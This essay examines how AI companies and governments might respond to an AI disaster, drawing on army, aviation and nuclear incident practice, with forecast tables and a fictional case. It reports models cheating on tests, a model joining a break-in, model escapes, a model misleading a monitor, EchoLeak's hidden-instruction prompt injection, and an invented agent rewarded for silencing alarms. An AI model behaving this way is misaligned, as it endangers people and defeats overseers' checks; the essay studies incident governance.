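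Something like this happened on a small scale in July. A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Altman was in Washington pressing for the quick release of the company's latest model, which had taken part in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Nvidia, which makes AI chips, launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to promote open AI tools for security. Hugging Face had been unable to use the leading American models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones. That was a real problem, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the alliance mostly a lobbying effort.

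The argument is strongest if AI goes quickly from too weak to be dangerous to too strong to stop. If progress is more gradual, moderately capable systems could fail visibly for the same reasons that would make stronger ones dangerous. The July models cheated on a test, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that rewarding cheating in training makes other bad behaviour more likely. That lesson could carry over to stronger systems, but someone has to look for it, and securing the test environment better would have been enough to end the embarrassment.

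### The case that it could go either way

The Iraq war shows how far a response can stray from the shock that prompted it. In the late 1990s, a group of American conservatives called for the overthrow of Saddam Hussein. President Bush's advisers disagreed about foreign policy, and an invasion was unlikely before September 2001. Then terrorists with no connection to Iraq attacked New York and Washington. Officials who had wanted to remove Saddam could now argue that the risk of him giving weapons of mass destruction to terrorists was too great. The administration persuaded much of the public, invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

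An AI disaster could strengthen both people who want to ban superintelligence and people who want to develop AI faster, with each side citing the same deaths. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence permanently and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A technology think tank told TheWrap that the ban would be a "profound mistake" because China would not stop. A disaster would at least bring forward plans about AI, so the response is unlikely to be as irrelevant as the invasion of Iraq was to the 9/11 attacks.

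*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists conditions under which an incident would lead to real restraint. The incident has to happen early enough and be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and respond by opposing further AI development rather than calling for more. Somebody also needs to have a workable response ready.

The essay applies most of these conditions to several imagined disasters. A pandemic would be shocking, but people might never know that AI had helped to cause it, and they would want AI's help to fight it. A cyberattack on essential services would be easier to blame on AI. In 2021, an attack on the company behind an American fuel pipeline led to shortages and panic buying. But people might see such attacks as normal, or respond by buying AI defences. The essay favours stopping AI development, so it sets a high bar for success.

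Timing matters because governments may lose the power to act. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that restraint becomes harder as powerful chips spread, as researchers find ways to do more with less computing power, and once companies release dangerous models. The severity of an incident matters too. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, the philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred examine a proposal to let AI accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban on advanced AI research. They note that companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch, while a huge one might come too late. They also doubt that it is permissible to allow serious harm for such an uncertain benefit.

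The optimists and pessimists may both be right, because they judge the response by different standards. Strict rules for companies that sell AI would satisfy most optimists, but Yudkowsky and Soares would call the same rules a failure if research on superintelligence continued.

### How far do armies resemble AI companies?

Military history is a useful guide only where AI companies behave like armies. A defeated army usually has years to rebuild before the next war, but an AI company that pauses immediately starts falling behind its competitors.

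*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race. Two developers each decide whether to be the first to launch an extremely powerful AI. Launching costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the first to launch gains its value *V*. If it isn't, both lose *D*. When the winner takes everything, going first is worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and letting the rival go first is worth −(1 − π)*D*. The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both cases, so going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π. If launching costs 10 billion dollars and π is 0.8, each side will race for any prize above 12.5 billion, however large *D* is.

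A disaster that only made people more afraid could even speed up the race. Suppose each developer thinks its own system has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's has a 0.7 chance. Each then wants to go first partly to stop the rival from going first. The threshold falls to (*I* − 0.1*D*)/0.8, which is 6.25 billion if *D* is 50 billion and zero if *D* is 100 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used a similar argument about countries. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) quotes him rejecting a complete pause partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

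But an accident can also teach developers that their own systems are less safe than they thought. If both lower π from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 20 billion, and they wait longer. A penalty that only the launching developer pays also raises the threshold. With a penalty of 20 billion for an unsafe launch and π at 0.8, the threshold is 17.5 billion. Rivalry therefore makes a voluntary slowdown less likely unless the disaster makes developers less confident in their own systems or costs them money that their rivals don't have to pay.

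Investors may be more patient than this suggests. Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it was delaying its next model (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), less than two weeks after it had raised 81 billion dollars on the stock market. But the delay was six weeks and did not follow a disaster, so it is weak evidence of how investors would react to a long one.

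AI companies also operate constantly. Millions of people use their models every day, so faults come to light much sooner than an army's do and are more likely to be corrected quickly. But constant operation leaves little time to practise a new way of working, which was a problem for Ukrainian units that rarely left the front. People can learn from frequent small failures, but they can also get used to them, as NASA did with falling foam. Companies will probably get good at preventing the kinds of incident they have already seen, but may miss what those incidents have in common.

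AI products also change within months. Fixes should spread faster than in armies, because a company can correct a fault once in training and every copy of the next model will have the correction, whereas an army has to retrain thousands of officers. But fixes may also go out of date faster, because a safeguard that suited one model may fail on the next. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies can't trace failures the way NASA did after a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and could identify the wire that probably started the fire, but nobody fully understands the system that training produces. Anthropic's reruns of its incidents showed that researchers can still learn a good deal from a model's behaviour, though the company found no single root cause.

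Founders still run Anthropic and OpenAI. They can order a change of approach quickly, as Anthropic's staff transfers in the spring suggest, whereas a general who wants a new doctrine has to persuade other generals. Founders are also harder to replace, and may be the last to accept that the company's basic strategy was wrong. They therefore make both rapid reform and stubborn refusal to change more likely, which makes predictions about any one company less certain.

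Governments know less about AI than the companies do. Companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and see early training data on future models months ahead (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Peter Wildeford, an AI policy specialist, told Common Dreams that the government needs to see what companies are building and can't rely on tests just before release. Officers led most changes of doctrine in Accorsi's data, and companies will probably keep similar control over how they train and test models, even if politicians are angry with them.

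### What the companies would do

Suppose that in 2027 a leading company's model plays a large part in an event that kills more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage, roughly California's legal threshold for a catastrophe. Suppose also that AI's role becomes public within weeks. The confidence levels below are rough judgements, because there are few comparable cases and none is very close.

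| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Within three months, the company and at least one rival announce more spending on monitoring and security | 95% | Fewer than two companies announce any |
| The company's first full account mainly blames something other than its own training and management, such as a contractor or a user | 70% | The account mainly blames its training or its managers' decisions |
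| Within three months, it reveals less about the causes than OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 | 60% | It publishes a detailed account and lets outside investigators publish theirs |
| It releases a more capable model within nine months | 70% | Nine months pass without one, although no government has forbidden it |
| No leading company gives an outsider the power to stop its training within two years, unless a law requires it | 85% | One signs a binding contract that does so |

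The safest prediction is that AI companies would spend more on monitoring, because nobody inside them would object. The security team would get more staff and computing power, and the teams that build models would carry on much as before. Israel did something similar after 1973, when it spent most of its new intelligence money on collecting more information. More monitoring would be partly the right response, since poor monitoring contributed to the incidents of 2026.

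The company would have to explain the disaster before it understood it, so it would probably first blame a contractor's wrong setting, which is easy to find and describe. Anthropic's first account in July tended towards the same kind of explanation, and the company changed it within six weeks. A company facing lawsuits over deaths would have more reason to keep to its first account, and its lawyers would advise it to publish less. The US consumer regulator's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic also suggest that companies would disclose less. But other companies might urgently want the details to protect themselves, and employees might leak them, so the prediction about disclosure is the least certain of the five.

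A fitting reform usually needs senior people who promote those who practise it. The AI companies' plans don't cover promoting staff, so the pace of releases will probably change little. OpenAI released a stronger model about six weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in. A disaster with deaths would probably bring a longer pause, but the company would need income and could lose customers to competitors. Lawfare adds that warnings about a model's dangers can also advertise its power.

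A voluntary slowdown is more likely if several companies agree to it. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* includes the argument that the most careful company would achieve little by stopping alone, because it would drop out of the race and lose its influence. The company could instead promise to slow down if all its competitors did, even at the risk of breaking competition law. A disaster might make such a deal possible, which is the main reason the last prediction is no higher than 85 per cent.

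### What governments would do

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| US officials use an existing power to restrict the model within a month, unless the company withdraws it first | 65% | The model stays on sale for a month with no order against it |
| Congress passes a law on AI safety within a year | 55% | A year passes without one |
| If it does, the law's main duties come from drafts published before the disaster | 85% | Most of the main duties appear in no earlier draft |
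| If it does, the law leaves companies free to decide what they reward models for in training | 85% | The law sets rules for training tasks or rewards |
| The United States and China sign no binding treaty limiting AI training within three years | 90% | They sign one |

The US government could act within days through export controls, which it used in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models. President Trump dislikes regulation, but that is less of an obstacle to a single order after a disaster than to a permanent law. The prediction about Congress is close to even odds because Congress acted much faster after the TWA explosion than after the Exxon Valdez spill, and because Trump would have to sign the law.

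Kingdon's work on policy windows suggests that if Congress did act, its members would choose from existing proposals. These include the July bills, the Sanders ban and the suggestions Amodei made in November. Ortutay reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. He also proposed blocking the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability unless safety improves to match. These ideas would address the causes of the 2026 incidents better than a kill switch would, but they would not specify how companies should train models, which few officials know enough to do.

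A law takes months, and in the meantime the government would have to cope with the disaster itself. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists 65 powers and skills a government might need in different AI emergencies. The team rated 13 of them and judged that a government could rarely use them in time without specific preparation. Governments would be better prepared for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where existing agencies could do part of the work, than for losing control of an AI. In some loss-of-control cases a government would need 12 of the 13, and the response could fail if any one of the 12 were missing. The ratings are the team's own and are meant as illustrations, but they suggest that officials would depend heavily on the company's staff in the first weeks, which would give the company a strong influence on the diagnosis.

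A treaty limiting AI training is the least likely response, since even Chernobyl quickly led only to agreements on warnings and help. A similar agreement to warn other countries about dangerous AI incidents is more plausible, because neither the United States nor China would have to give up much.

### One disaster, two kinds of blame

Calder, a fictional company, sells an AI agent that helps an electricity company manage its network. Calder trained the agent partly on tasks that gave higher scores for fewer alarms. During a cold week in January, transformers begin to overheat and the agent switches off their alarms. The transformers fail, 300,000 homes lose power for four days, and 90 people die.

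A contractor had given the agent permission to change the alarm settings, against the advice in Calder's instructions. The previous autumn, two of Calder's testers had reported that the model sometimes silenced alarms, but the company's founder and chief executive released the model anyway because a rival was about to launch a similar product.

Suppose the contractor's mistake comes out first and the testers' report stays private. Newspapers print the contractor's name, and the electricity company sues. Calder publishes an accurate account of the wrong setting, locks the alarm controls in all its products and pays for better monitoring. Officials now consult its engineers. Congress asks what went wrong, and Calder helps to draft a law requiring a licence to install such agents. Six months later Calder releases a stronger model.

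Most of this is sensible, because the contractor's error was real and the locked controls will prevent a repeat. But Calder still rewards its models for keeping alarms low. The two testers see colleagues who worked on the new model get promoted, and they stop writing such reports. In the second year, an agent that manages a hospital group's medicines stops passing on warnings about shortages. Its permissions are set correctly this time, but Calder trained it to keep alarms low.

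Now suppose somebody leaks the testers' report in the first week. The public blames the chief executive, and Calder can no longer direct the response. Politicians who had hesitated to support an AI bill now want to be seen voting for one. Congress takes an existing draft, adds a rule that an independent auditor must see all safety tests before a release, and passes it by the autumn. Investigators learn from the leaked report that the agent had silenced alarms before anyone gave it the wrong permission. This leads them to the training tasks, which Calder has to change.

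This version does more to address the cause, but it has its own dangers. The board might dismiss the chief executive and present that as the reform. A founder with enough loyal shareholders might stay in charge, much as Nasser stayed in power after the defeat of 1967. Calder's lawyers might tell employees not to put doubts in writing, so the auditor would see no warnings in the files. Rivals might say their own products are safer and speed up to win Calder's customers, as in the race model.

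The first version seems more likely after an accident with a product on sale, because there is usually a customer or contractor to blame and the company holds most of the evidence. No customer was involved when OpenAI's own test went wrong in July, and the attorneys general blamed OpenAI directly. A leak or a court order could later change the account of what happened, but by then Congress might already have passed the licensing law.

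In the leaked version, politicians learned about the fault in training because the document that embarrassed the chief executive also described it. If the testers had found nothing and only the contractor had been at fault, the same anger at the chief executive would have led to strict rules on releases but done nothing about careless installers.

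## Which arrangements make the right lesson more likely?

In the invented case of Calder, two testers found the fault in training months before anyone died, but their report went no further than a chief executive who wanted to release the model. Real organisations lose warnings in similar ways. An engineer's memos about a stuck valve never reached Three Mile Island, and OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after a security alert in June 2026. Research on armies, aviation and AI describes arrangements that help such warnings reach people who can act on them.

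### How the British army found out that it was failing

In *Detecting the Need for Change*, Hunzeker and Harkness study how an army discovers that its methods are failing, a step that most work on military change omits. Soldiers at the front see failure first, but they rarely have time to work out whether a bad plan, bad luck or a strong enemy caused it. Their commanders get far too many reports. By the end of the First World War, British headquarters in France handled 195,000 telegrams a month.

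They argue that an army needs a permanent group to sift these reports, made up of soldiers who have recently fought and specialists who know the enemy and the kind of war. Its members must be able to criticise senior officers without harming their own careers. Its findings should go straight to the commanders who direct the fighting, because they can change what units do.

The theory comes from a small campaign in the Southern Cameroons, a West African territory that Britain governed. Guerrillas fighting the French-backed government of neighbouring Cameroon had set up camps there, and Britain sent a battalion in August 1960. The battalion's intelligence team included three officers from Special Branch, the police department that dealt with subversion, who had long worked in the territory. The team toured the companies in the field and sent commanders a report every fortnight, and the surviving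 copies are full of comments in the margins. Officers criticised policy freely, and the battalion's commander wrote in his handover report that the government had sent troops without giving them a mission.

The team identified three problems. First, raids on the camps rarely surprised the guerrillas, who escaped over the border. One raid looked like a success until British officers attached to French forces reported that the same guerrillas had reappeared on the other side. Second, there were too few translators, so information from prisoners was out of date before anyone could use it. Third, the government had not declared a state of emergency, so soldiers could not shoot unless someone shot at them first.

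The mission still failed, and Britain withdrew after 15 months with at least 1,000 guerrillas remaining in the territory. Only people above the battalion could declare an emergency or recruit translators, and they preferred to leave. The army learned what was wrong from good feedback, but that feedback did not give anyone a reason to fix it.

Hunzeker and Harkness then tested the theory on British infantry attacks in the First World War. From mid-1915 the infantry generally advanced in long waves behind shellfire. The army lost 43,000 men at Loos that autumn for almost no ground, and nearly 58,000 on the first day of the Somme in July 1916. Some divisions experimented with looser formations, but headquarters mainly concluded that the existing approach needed more careful planning.

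Headquarters was badly informed. The army in France had grown from six divisions to 70, and each division and corps used its own report forms. Senior staff officers had stopped visiting the front because too many of them were dying there. The War Office in London published pamphlets of tips from the trenches, but nobody examined the tips closely.

In February 1917 British army headquarters created a Training Branch, which brought staff officers and front-line commanders together to assess what worked and write the manuals. A new manual reorganised the platoon, a unit of a few dozen men, so that it had its own light machine guns and rifle grenades and could fight its way forward. By 1918 the army's infantry tactics were much more flexible.

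This is a good comparison, because the army, the enemy and the commander-in-chief stayed the same. But the new platoon manual came out in the same month the branch began work, so much of the thinking behind it must be older. The army also had far more shells by then. Hunzeker and Harkness say only that the branch was one important cause. We also learn little from this case about protecting dissent, since they believe the British army tolerated dissent throughout the war. Better evidence that dissent needs protection comes from armies that don't protect it, such as the Russian army in Ukraine, whose officers hide bad news from superiors who punish it.

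### How aviation separates investigation from punishment

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents but cannot make rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes and enforces them. Because the board has no rules of its own to defend, it can blame the FAA for a bad one. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI systems in use, argues that without this separation companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

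A third agency, NASA, collects confidential reports of near misses on behalf of the FAA, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes. The scheme followed a crash in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody warned pilots at other airlines. NASA removes names before it passes a report on. The FAA generally does not penalise pilots for an unintentional mistake if they report it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

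The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its recommendations, and the transport department must by law answer those addressed to it within 90 days and give reasons for any it rejects. The board grades the answers publicly and, when it closes a recommendation, records whether the response was acceptable. By its own count, recipients across all kinds of transport have adopted about four in five of its recommendations. That is a high rate for a body that cannot order anyone to act, but the count weights a new warning label the same as a redesigned cockpit, and the board may avoid recommending things it knows nobody will accept.

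The system can still fail. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board went through the records only after the crash, and counted 85 occasions in the previous three years or so when helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close there. It blamed the FAA partly for failing to review its data and to act on recommendations to move the helicopters away (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). The Senate had unanimously passed a safety bill in December 2025, a month before the board reached that conclusion, but the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House. The House passed a different bill by 396 votes to 10, and by late July 2026 the two chambers had still not agreed on a text.

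A sound investigation doesn't guarantee a fitting remedy either. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, gives the response to a 2009 plane crash near Buffalo as an example of rules that follow from an incident. After the victims' families campaigned for stricter rules, Congress ordered the minimum flying experience for co-pilots to be raised from 190 hours to 1,500. But both pilots in the crash already had well over 1,500 hours, and the board had blamed the captain's wrong reaction to a warning that the plane was about to stall.

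### What researchers propose for AI

Companies often have to decide during a crisis whether an event counts as an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that official definitions conflict. The European Union's AI Act requires actual harm, while a widely used public database also includes events that nearly caused harm. AI has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses, although other dangerous industries do.

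Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that companies decide in advance what counts as an incident. Before releasing a powerful system, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the system cannot help a novice attack an electricity grid. Any later event that weakened one of the claims would count as an incident, and the company would have 24 hours to tell the government.

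Ortega's proposal would cover warnings as well as disasters. American nuclear companies already work under similar rules. In 2024 one had to report that a backup containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Ortega admits that companies would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the government could review each case before release. His proposal applies only to systems released to the public, so it would not have covered a break-in by an unreleased model during a test, though he says it could be extended.

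Ortega supports his proposal mostly by analogy, justifying each part by its resemblance to rules for aviation, nuclear power or biological research. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that these comparisons can supply useful concepts and warnings even when the two fields differ a lot, but that copying a policy directly requires the fields to be much more alike. Ortega's argument depends on this closer similarity.

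An investigation also needs records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025) list what companies should keep, including the instructions an agent received, its written reasoning, its actions, what its tools returned, and every change to the system. They noted that Anthropic kept business customers' data for 30 days by default, and that some customers of both Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep nothing. They recommend that companies keep records for a standard period, extend it when something goes wrong, and keep records of risky uses for longer.

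EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public information doesn't show whether the model mistook those instructions for the user's or recognised that they came from someone else and obeyed anyway, and the two faults need different repairs. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is stronger evidence that keeping records helps. It found its first three incidents within a day because it had kept the records of its tests, and it corrected its diagnosis by restarting models from points in those records.

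Ezell and colleagues also propose a method for finding causes, in which investigators look for faults in how the company built the system, in the situation it worked in, and in how the agent handled the task. In Calder's case, the contractor's wrong permission belongs to the situation, and the training that rewarded low alarms belongs to how the company built the agent, so an investigator using the method would have to look beyond the contractor. The method borrows from established accident research, but they apply it only to EchoLeak, where most of the information is missing, so it is unclear whether investigators who use it find causes that others miss.

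Comparing many incidents could show what they have in common, and the record of the biggest airlines suggests that even leading companies can learn from each other's failures. But collecting AI incidents for comparison raises large practical problems. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers have not settled whether the same fault in thousands of copies of a model is one incident or thousands. A shared collection would also need reports from people, because software does not find every incident. In one study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, of cloud services that run generative AI, people reported 38 per cent of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest.

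The most ambitious proposal is regular outside auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors interview staff, read records of how the company makes decisions, and examine its training and its models, including those it uses only internally. A serious incident would trigger a new review. OpenAI set the scope of the August reviews by METR and Redwood researchers, a weakness that such audits would address.

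Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The first is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only the fourth would rule out serious deception by the company, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. Financial audits and product testing give some reason to think such audits can work. Several of the paper's contributors belong to organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from a market for audits, though that does not make them wrong.

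### Secrecy, punishment and the shortage of experts

Companies' concern that investigators would see trade secrets and security weaknesses is a good reason to limit what investigators publish, but a weak reason to keep them out. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential material to accountants, possible buyers and the hackers they hire to test their defences. They suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. Secrecy also harms the company, because staff who cannot discuss a failure are less likely to understand it.

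The fear of punishment is harder to address. The consumer regulator is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In December, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported that House Democrats also planned to investigate AI companies, after models carried out hacks during tests. Ezell and colleagues add that companies do not know what liability they take on by documenting an incident thoroughly.

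Aviation protects the report and the person who makes it. American law also bars people suing for damages from using the board's conclusions as evidence. Copying this for AI would be awkward, because the report would come from a company rather than one employee, and the company could use its confession to escape responsibility for recklessness. It would be better to protect employees who report, so that testers like Calder's have somewhere safe to take their reports. Companies would also be protected when they report near misses, but would remain liable for the harm they cause.

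There are also too few experts outside the companies. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditors, which would protect auditors' independence but further reduce the supply of experts. The NTSB, which has only about 400 staff, asks airlines and manufacturers to lend engineers to investigations that its staff lead. The nuclear industry's inspecting body borrowed experienced staff from other plants, but AI companies would be unlikely to welcome a competitor's engineers. AI can read records far faster than people can, but investigators could not rely on it alone, because Anthropic's AI monitor treated a model's false statement that its surroundings were simulated as true.

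### Collecting reports without acting on them

Sidhu and colleagues warn that collecting information about incidents does not by itself produce learning. European law illustrates the risk. It requires companies to investigate serious incidents but, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report the findings. The European Commission's draft reporting form does, however, have space for a final account of the causes.

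An investigating body also needs protection from politicians. In 2022 the US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, partly modelled on the NTSB. In a 2024 report, the board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate after hackers linked to China had read American officials' email. In January 2025 the government dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another Chinese operation. It didn't need a vote in Congress because the board had been created by executive order. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal to create a new board by law, which would make it harder to abolish.

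An organisation can keep doing more of the same as long as nobody makes it explain why it rejected the alternative. The arrangements most likely to change this have the problem diagnosed by people who do not gain from the remedy, and then require the company to answer them in public. The table applies each arrangement to the incidents of 2026. The verdicts are judgements, since nobody has tried most of these arrangements on AI companies.

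| Arrangement | What it might have changed in 2026 | Counters more of the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident definitions agreed in advance | OpenAI might have had to report in June, if the rules covered tests | No: it documents the problem sooner |
| Retained logs | Little, because both companies had kept records of their tests | No, but investigators cannot find causes without them |
| Causal analysis that must cover training | Anthropic's first account would have had to examine its models' training | Yes, if an outsider checks it |
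| Analysis across companies | Researchers might have linked an escape that Anthropic disclosed in April to OpenAI's | Partly: it reveals patterns but obliges nobody to act |
| Protected reporting by staff | People who noticed trouble at OpenAI in May could have told an outsider | Yes, if the outsider can investigate |
| Independent investigators with full access | They could have looked beyond the week that OpenAI chose | Yes |
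| Public recommendations that require an answer | Companies would have had to say whether they would change how they reward models | Yes: refusing to change becomes a public decision |

Ortega would go further and let the government order every relevant company to adopt its recommendations. That would stop companies from ignoring a good diagnosis, but it would also impose a bad one on the whole industry at once. While the causes of AI incidents remain this uncertain, a duty to answer within 90 days is a safer start. A company that disagreed could explain why, and later incidents would help show who was right.
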